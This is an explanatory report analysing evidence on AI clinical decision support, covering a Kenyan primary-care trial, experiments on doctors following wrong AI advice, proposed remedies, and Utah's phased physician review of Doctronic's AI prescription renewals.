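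Two accounts of the same trial data differ on whether failures were more or less common with the tool, because one compares raw totals and the other uses an adjusted odds ratio. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives failure rates of 2.2% with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients) and 2.0% without it (94 of 4,654). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in failures with the tool, which was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, where a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool. Without adjustment, the odds ratio would be about 1.08.

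The two figures differ because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If clinics with many patients in the tool group also have higher failure rates for other reasons, the raw totals will make the tool look worse than it is.

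| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 32 of 1,250 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

The tool did better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients were in the clinic with more failures. The trial's adjusted figure accounts for differences between clinics and between individual officers, so it is the better guide.

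Even so, the estimate doesn't show that the tool worked. Its 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which covers anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. If the tool had no effect, about 13% of such trials would still produce an estimate at least this far from 1 by chance. The raw difference is even weaker evidence, at about seven patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

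The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these aren't 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The trial also can't rule out rare harm. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group were hospitalized or died, and reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that care with the tool is equally safe.

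### Better notes, but little change in treatment

The expert panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool got better ratings for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the completeness of the note (1.68) and the treatment plan (1.71). All three differences were statistically significant.

epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) describes these officers as about 70% more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis, a full note and a sound plan, which overstates the gain. If 60% of diagnoses earned a good rating without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise that to about 72%.

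The results for particular treatments were less encouraging. The researchers found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, in malaria prescriptions, or in how often officers diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and to 79% when they didn't. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements.

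The notes may also have improved more than the care. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, and a copied plan earns a good rating even if the patient never receives the treatment. But at least one change went beyond the notes. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

### Good advice that officers did not follow

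The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. The paper's flow diagram shows that few of these were cases where officers trusted the model when they shouldn't have.

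| What the officer did | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the officer left out some or all of the advice. Of the 918 pieces of advice that the panel considered safe, officers followed 180 fully, 532 partly and 206 not at all. Unsafe advice was a much smaller problem in these clinics, although officers followed 9 of the 42 unsafe pieces fully and 16 partly.

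"Partly" covers a wide range of responses because an alert often contains several suggestions. An officer who adds a missing diagnosis but skips a recommended test has dealt with some of the problem. Officers may also have had good reasons they didn't record, such as a patient refusing a test. The true share of poor decisions is therefore probably below 71.6%, but unrecorded reasons would have to be very common to explain most of these cases.

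The button-operated version had the same problem. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, even though physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from this version found that 99% of its guidance matched local guidelines. The physicians also found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Penda's own staff had earlier audited 99 of the version's outputs and rated none unsafe. If 7.8% had been harmful by their standard too, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000, so the two teams almost certainly judged harm differently. This is a reason to be careful with any single safety rating, including the trial's 4.2%.

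Poor timing and too many alerts made the advice less useful. When Penda tested running the check only as patients left for the laboratory or pharmacy, officers had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the alert came too late. People also learned to ignore alerts when there were too many. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour and that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time.

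In early 2025 some officers may not have seen the alerts. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died after AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda couldn't establish whether the officer saw the alerts, because red alerts were not yet appearing reliably.

Penda did get officers to act on more alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not officers had the tool. Managers and respected colleagues then coached the officers who had it and showed each one how they ranked against their peers. Their rate fell to 20%, while the rate among officers without the tool stayed at about 40%. The randomised trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it tested a weaker form of the programme.

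Rewarding officers for clearing red alerts treats every alert as correct, so it also rewards officers who defer to a wrong one. Penda would measure appropriate reliance better by having physicians review a sample of alerts, then counting separately how often officers ignored sound advice and how often they followed unsafe advice.

### Why better decisions may not show up in patients' health

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Many colds, for example, clear up despite an unnecessary antibiotic. In the trial, about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, although raters in the earlier study had found treatment errors in about half of all visits. The two studies used different standards, but most of those errors evidently did not lead to a failure within two weeks.

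This limits how much the tool could have achieved. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of errors of every kind, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.74%, a drop of fewer than three per 1,000 patients. The real effect would be smaller if some failures have other causes, and larger if the tool is especially good at catching dangerous mistakes.

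Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had missed it, he might well have counted as a success at day 14. A patient whose high blood pressure was missed might also count as a success then, because the condition does most of its damage over years.

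Patients' behaviour can make good care look worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given a medicine that physicians considered inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medicines. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be dissatisfied without one, so an officer who rightly refuses may see more of them return with the same symptoms, which the trial could count as treatment failure.

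The control group may also have learned from the tool. The trial began only days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some officers in the control group had probably just used AI Consult for eleven weeks. In that study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If officers in the control group kept those habits, the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

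A larger trial could settle whether there is a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed theirs to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The standard approximation for the number of patients needed is:

**patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ is the failure rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Like the trial's own sample size, the totals below include 50% more patients, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, and enough extra to cover losing 10% of patients before the trial ends.

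| Reduction in treatment failure | Failure rates | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% and 1.0% | About 8,000 |
| 25% | 2.0% and 1.5% | About 36,000 |
| 13% | 2.0% and 1.74% | About 140,000 |
| 10% | 2.0% and 1.8% | About 240,000 |

The trial's target of 9,000 patients was reasonable for detecting a very large effect but far too small for a modest one. Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the trial paper, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. According to the paper, detecting even modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer than treatment failures, would take more than 100,000. At the pace of the Kenyan trial, enrolling 140,000 patients would take more than three years, by which time Penda would probably be using a different model.

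## Doctors who followed wrong advice

In the Kenyan trial, officers ignored sound advice far more often than they followed unsafe advice. In other experiments, some doctors gave up correct judgements because a system disagreed. The usual explanation is that people have limited attention, so they look hardest where they expect mistakes and check a system less once it has mostly been right.

Up to a point, it is sensible for doctors to check answers less as errors become rarer. Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to check an answer. If 2% of answers are wrong, the doctor finds an average of one mistake per 100 minutes of checking. If 0.1% are wrong, finding one takes about 33 hours, and the doctor might do more good by spending that time with patients.

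### Why people stop checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

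After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. That comparison doesn't show by itself that people check a more accurate system less, but it suggests that they stop checking once a system's behaviour seems settled.

People caught the system's failures very efficiently when monitoring it was their only task, however reliable it was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, later found the same pattern across other studies. But a doctor reading a model's suggestion is usually also talking to a patient, writing notes and running late.

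*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues built up radiologists' trust before testing it. They asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
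|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much this contributed to the errors. The suggestions were also simulated, and a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long.

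Doctors make the same mistake outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

None of these systems was a language model. The studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* had not directly tested whether people defer more to a language model because it is fluent.

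### Physicians trained to question AI

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from following wrong advice, in a randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

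In an experiment in the summer of 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

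Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

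These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the effect of the flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, physicians given flawed advice averaged about 62% on the rest, by either measure.

The course evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. The trial also had no group working without advice. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and then missed a hard diagnosis would also have scored badly. The 14-point gap therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and automation bias may explain only part of it.

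*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. At least some of the harm in experiments like these therefore comes from the advice itself.

The analysis also leaves out six of the 50 physicians recorded in *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol. In a trial this small, six people could noticeably change the size of the effect, though probably not its direction.

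Half of the cases in one group contained an error, far more than a clinic would accept. Physicians who noticed one mistake may have become suspicious of the rest. The trial may therefore understate the share of errors that physicians miss when errors are rare.

### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

Developers often add citations so that doctors can check a model's answer against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), from the German Cancer Research Center and elsewhere, studied how doctors use these citations. They built a system called CORA that searches skin-disease guidelines and a textbook, then answers from the passages it finds. In the experiment with doctors, Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote the answers.

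The study involved 46 physicians from 21 countries, nearly half of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and judged whether each source contained enough information to support it. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

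| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Wrong advice accounts for 17 of the 23 overturned answers. In the other six, CORA agreed with the physician's correct answer, but the physician changed it, perhaps after second thoughts or by mistake.

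Chanda and colleagues measure reliance with two rates, which count only the cases where following or rejecting CORA would change the result:

**relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to CORA's right answer ÷ cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right**

**relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong**

Perfectly appropriate reliance would score 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. A physician who always copied CORA would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The actual rates were 64.3% (110 of 171) for AI reliance and 64.6% (31 of 48) for self-reliance, so these physicians were clearly not following CORA blindly.

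Physicians would have done better by copying every answer CORA gave. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, while physicians using it were right in 82.6%. They lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Medical Economics reports that in other research, adding a person to double-check the AI's work also made the results worse where AI alone did better than people.

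This is a serious reason to doubt that human review always adds safety, but the study is weak support for removing the doctor. It used only the 45.5% of questions for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient. It also counted every wrong answer equally, although some mistakes would harm a patient much more than others. Physicians with perfect judgement about when to follow CORA would have reached 94%, so better checking could have improved results a lot.

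The citations had a more worrying effect. The table separates the cases by whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | Citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

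Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when the wrong advice appeared to have support, but almost always kept it when the advice did not. Chanda and colleagues explain that a source can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. A reader who recognises the topic may mistake the source for proof.

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, it was CORA in 121 of the 144 cases with apparent support. Siding with CORA in these cases was usually correct, but the habit left physicians with little defence against its wrong answers in the other 23.

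The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those already half persuaded by it might have judged its sources more generously and then changed their minds, even if the sources had no influence. The groups are also small, so the 95% interval for the 34.8% is wide, from 17% to 53%, although even its upper end is well below the 92% without support.

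The study also had no separate control group, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. The breakdown suggests this effect was small. In the 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong, no physician corrected the answer on a second look. However, these may have been the hardest questions, and CORA's wrong answer may have led physicians away from the right one.

Doctors in a clinic might check sources less carefully than the physicians in this study, who had to judge every source before they could continue and had relevant sentences highlighted for them. A busy doctor may see that an answer has citations and not open any of them.

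### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 28 pathology experts. The AI was an image model that detects cells, not a language model. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

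An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test. By this measure, the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good. Of 560 AI-supported assessments, 38 went from right to wrong after wrong advice, and 29 went from wrong to right after correct advice.

Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A more accurate estimate can still be on the wrong side of the threshold. If 26% of the cells are tumour cells, a pathologist who first says 40%, then says 24% after seeing an AI estimate of 20%, has cut the error from 14 points to 2 but crossed the threshold. A hospital that tracked only the average error would miss this harm.

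The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found across other medical specialties. But those assessments include every case in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In the CORA study, wrong advice overturned a right answer in 2.3% of all decisions, but in 35% of the decisions where it could have done so. The 35% figure is the better guide to what happens when a model fails.

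These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. But the resulting estimates were off by 27.8 points on average under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Participants also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating a percentage by eye is imprecise, and a pathologist who says 24% one day might say 27% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without advice, so it can't show how many estimates would have crossed the threshold anyway.

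### Losing skill through long use

Complacent doctors don't look for errors they could catch, but years of relying on a tool might leave a doctor unable to see an error even when looking for it. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* covered the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. The centres in the study had introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the video during the examination. Like the pathology system, it was not a language model.

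Before the tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28% of colonoscopies. After its introduction, the share fell to about 22% in colonoscopies they did without it. A missed adenoma may not cause symptoms for years, so neither the doctor nor the patient would soon notice the decline.

Critics pointed out that this comparison was observational and that the centres did more colonoscopies after the tool arrived, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Patients examined without AI in the later period may also have differed from those examined earlier.

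Even if the tool caused the decline, a few months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have come to rely on its prompts and searched less carefully without them, which could be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool for a long period, then test all of them without it.

It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. Spotting a growth on a moving image depends on constant visual attention, while diagnosis from a history and test results depends more on knowledge. That knowledge could fade more slowly, or doctors could take longer to notice it fading.

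If physicians lost skill, more of CORA's errors would lead to wrong decisions, even if physicians trusted it no more than before. CORA gave 92 wrong answers. Physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of those cases and kept it in 31, so 66% of CORA's errors ended in a wrong decision. Suppose that after years of reliance they started with the right answer in only 30 of the 92 cases and kept it at the same rate. They would then end up right in about 19 cases, and 79% of CORA's errors would end in a wrong decision.

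Medical Economics gives two reasons why physicians working with AI do worse than expected. They lose skill, and they tend to distrust and override algorithms, a tendency that is strongest among highly trained experts. The same doctor could reject good advice while skilled and then fail to spot bad advice after losing that skill.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's. This gives them something to compare the advice with, but they can still abandon a correct answer. The physicians in the CORA study answered first and still abandoned 17 right answers after seeing wrong advice. The pathologists had also made their own estimates, two weeks before they saw the advice. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither shows how much answering first helped.

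A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians did better with either order than with conventional resources. Physicians working with the AI still showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

Answering first also leaves a record. A hospital that stores both the first and the final answer can count how often advice turned a right decision into a wrong one. Without the first answer, a doctor's own mistake and one caused by the model look the same in the file.

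Warnings about doubtful advice have the best evidence so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

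Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly double the estimate. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped, though physicians could use only the traffic light to decide which cases to check.

This remedy probably works less well on a model's own mistakes than on the planted errors used to test it. The researchers had altered the advice, so three other models had a good chance of noticing the error. When a leading model makes a mistake of its own, other models may find the same case difficult and make the same mistake. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and a physician who had learned to trust it would have even less reason to check. A fairer test would use errors the model made without interference.

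The evidence that explanations help doctors spot wrong advice is weaker. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with a systematically biased imaging AI. The clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw only the AI's predictions and to 63.9% when they also saw its explanations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

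An explanation helps only if it is easier to check than the answer. If it cites a potassium level of 6.8, a doctor can look at the laboratory result. Three paragraphs on why a diagnosis fits the symptoms are harder to check and may simply be persuasive. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. The CORA results suggest that a system should cite the exact sentence that proves a claim and warn the reader when there isn't one. Chanda and colleagues propose testing designs of this kind.

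Another approach is to make people do some of the work themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that occasionally handing control back to the operator prevents complacency. A clinic could do this by withholding the model's advice in a random 5% of cases until the doctor has decided. If advice adds 12 percentage points of accuracy, as it did in the CORA study, withholding it altogether in those cases would lower overall accuracy by 0.6 points. Showing it afterwards would recover some of that loss. The clinic could also track the doctors' unaided accuracy over the years to see whether their skills were fading.

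Planting test errors in the model's output could also keep reviewers alert, because they would see mistakes more often. The experiments with physicians and radiologists measured how many planted errors people missed, but did not test whether seeing errors regularly made them more careful. The 1993 flight experiment offers some indirect support, since people kept watching a system whose reliability changed.

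Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring the share of errors that reviewers miss, which an organisation needs to estimate how many errors go uncaught. A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day from a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time meets a real error about once every ten working days, so measuring the miss rate from real errors would take years. With two planted errors a day, the organisation would have 80 after eight weeks, enough to estimate a miss rate of 30% to within about ten percentage points.

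The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. They also have to be harmless, so if a reviewer approves a planted overdose, something else must stop it before it reaches the pharmacy.

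## Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing a system in which an AI would eventually decide by itself, whereas a clinician made every decision in Penda's clinics and in the experiments on wrong advice. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI questions patients about a drug they already take and decides whether to renew the prescription. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in such decisions.

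In the pilot's first phase, physicians check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The plan is to withdraw this check in stages, so Utah has to decide how much evidence it needs before letting a model renew prescriptions without it.

### How a renewal works

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

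The agreement lists 192 drugs. Most treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but the list also includes contraceptives, blood thinners and a few short-term remedies such as cough medicine. Doctronic may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) adds in a May policy memo that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the office says in the same memo that kidney tests are relevant to it.

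A patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph and compares them with records from Surescripts, a prescription data network. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a fee of $4 per renewal.

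The AI must pass a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician. If the AI doesn't clear a request, the patient can have a free video visit, according to Medical Economics (2026).

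The AI gets much of its information from the patient. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not blood test results or a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. A patient who doesn't mention newly diagnosed kidney disease could get a renewal that looks correct on every point the AI checked.

Patients may also try to deceive the system. Outside testers who attacked it found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

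### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the AI office in 2024 and let it temporarily suspend rules for companies that want to test AI. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for renewals that would otherwise count as unlawful practice, if the company keeps to the terms. A Doctronic physician who is the named prescriber but never interacts with the patient gets similar protection. Federal law still applies, although the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

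The waiver does not stop an injured patient from suing. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the state prepared for its medical board, lists clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

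### Three phases of physician review

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision | Afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total. Becker's Hospital Review and Medical Economics instead describe it as 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Drug Topics (2026) describes it as 250 requests. Medical Economics attributes the per-class rule to Doctronic, so the company may have intended a stricter check than the state requires.

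The difference matters because the drug list has nine classes. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would cover 2,250 renewals, while reviewing 250 patients in total may give physicians very few cases in some classes. For example, five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients were spread evenly across the list, six or seven of the first 250 would take one of those five drugs. Finding no errors in seven cases would still be compatible with a true error rate as high as 35%.

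Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. Under the agreement and the Utah Department of Commerce's letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), clinicians instead review prescriptions soon after they are issued. The AI office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the terms could have changed since, but the two state documents are the better guide.

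Each phase changes what a review can achieve. The table below assumes that 1% of 10,000 renewals are wrong and that physicians notice 80% of the errors they review. It doesn't account for pharmacists or patients catching errors.

| | Errors stopped before release | Errors found afterwards | Errors never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Phase two | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Phase three, with a 10% sample | 0 | 8 | 92 |

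Finding an error afterwards can still protect the patient. A physician who reviews a renewal the next day can phone the patient before they have taken many pills, although with a blood thinner even a short delay could matter. In phase three, review mainly measures how well the system works. Reviewers might find that the AI keeps missing a particular drug interaction, and the state could then stop the pilot, but for most patients the pharmacist would be the only person checking the renewal.

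The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. The state's letter requires "consistent safety" before the pilot can move to phase two. Without a minimum set in advance, the state could easily come to see whatever score Doctronic achieves as good enough.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The table restates the percentages from Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget as numbers per 1,000 requests.

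| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| | Neither found it appropriate | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Physician agreed | 193 |
| | Physician found it overcautious | 87 |

Press accounts quote both 91% and 97% as the rate of agreement. The first physician accepted 655 of the 720 recommended renewals (91%), and either the first or the second physician found 698 of them appropriate (97%).

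The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have supported the renewal in only 622 of the 720 cases, or 86%.

Neither figure measures the AI's accuracy. A physician who asks for more information hasn't necessarily found a mistake, so 91% may understate how often the AI was right. But the physicians judged renewals using information the AI had gathered. If a patient left out something important, the AI and both physicians could agree on the wrong decision.

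The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, whose employer wants the pilot to succeed. In its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reports that the physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The second reviews can't support that comparison because they were triggered by disagreement, so they cover only the cases most likely to divide physicians. The comparison would be useful if two physicians had independently judged a random sample of cases.

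The escalation results are more encouraging, since physicians thought 69% of the escalated cases needed their attention, and both reviewers were unconvinced by only 3% of the recommended renewals. The agents in the Princeton study were much worse at predicting which of their own cases would go wrong, but some of Doctronic's escalation triggers, such as a dose that differs from the pharmacy record, are easier to detect than an error in the AI's reasoning.

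The disagreements also seem to have been mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases where its AI and physicians disagreed, none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

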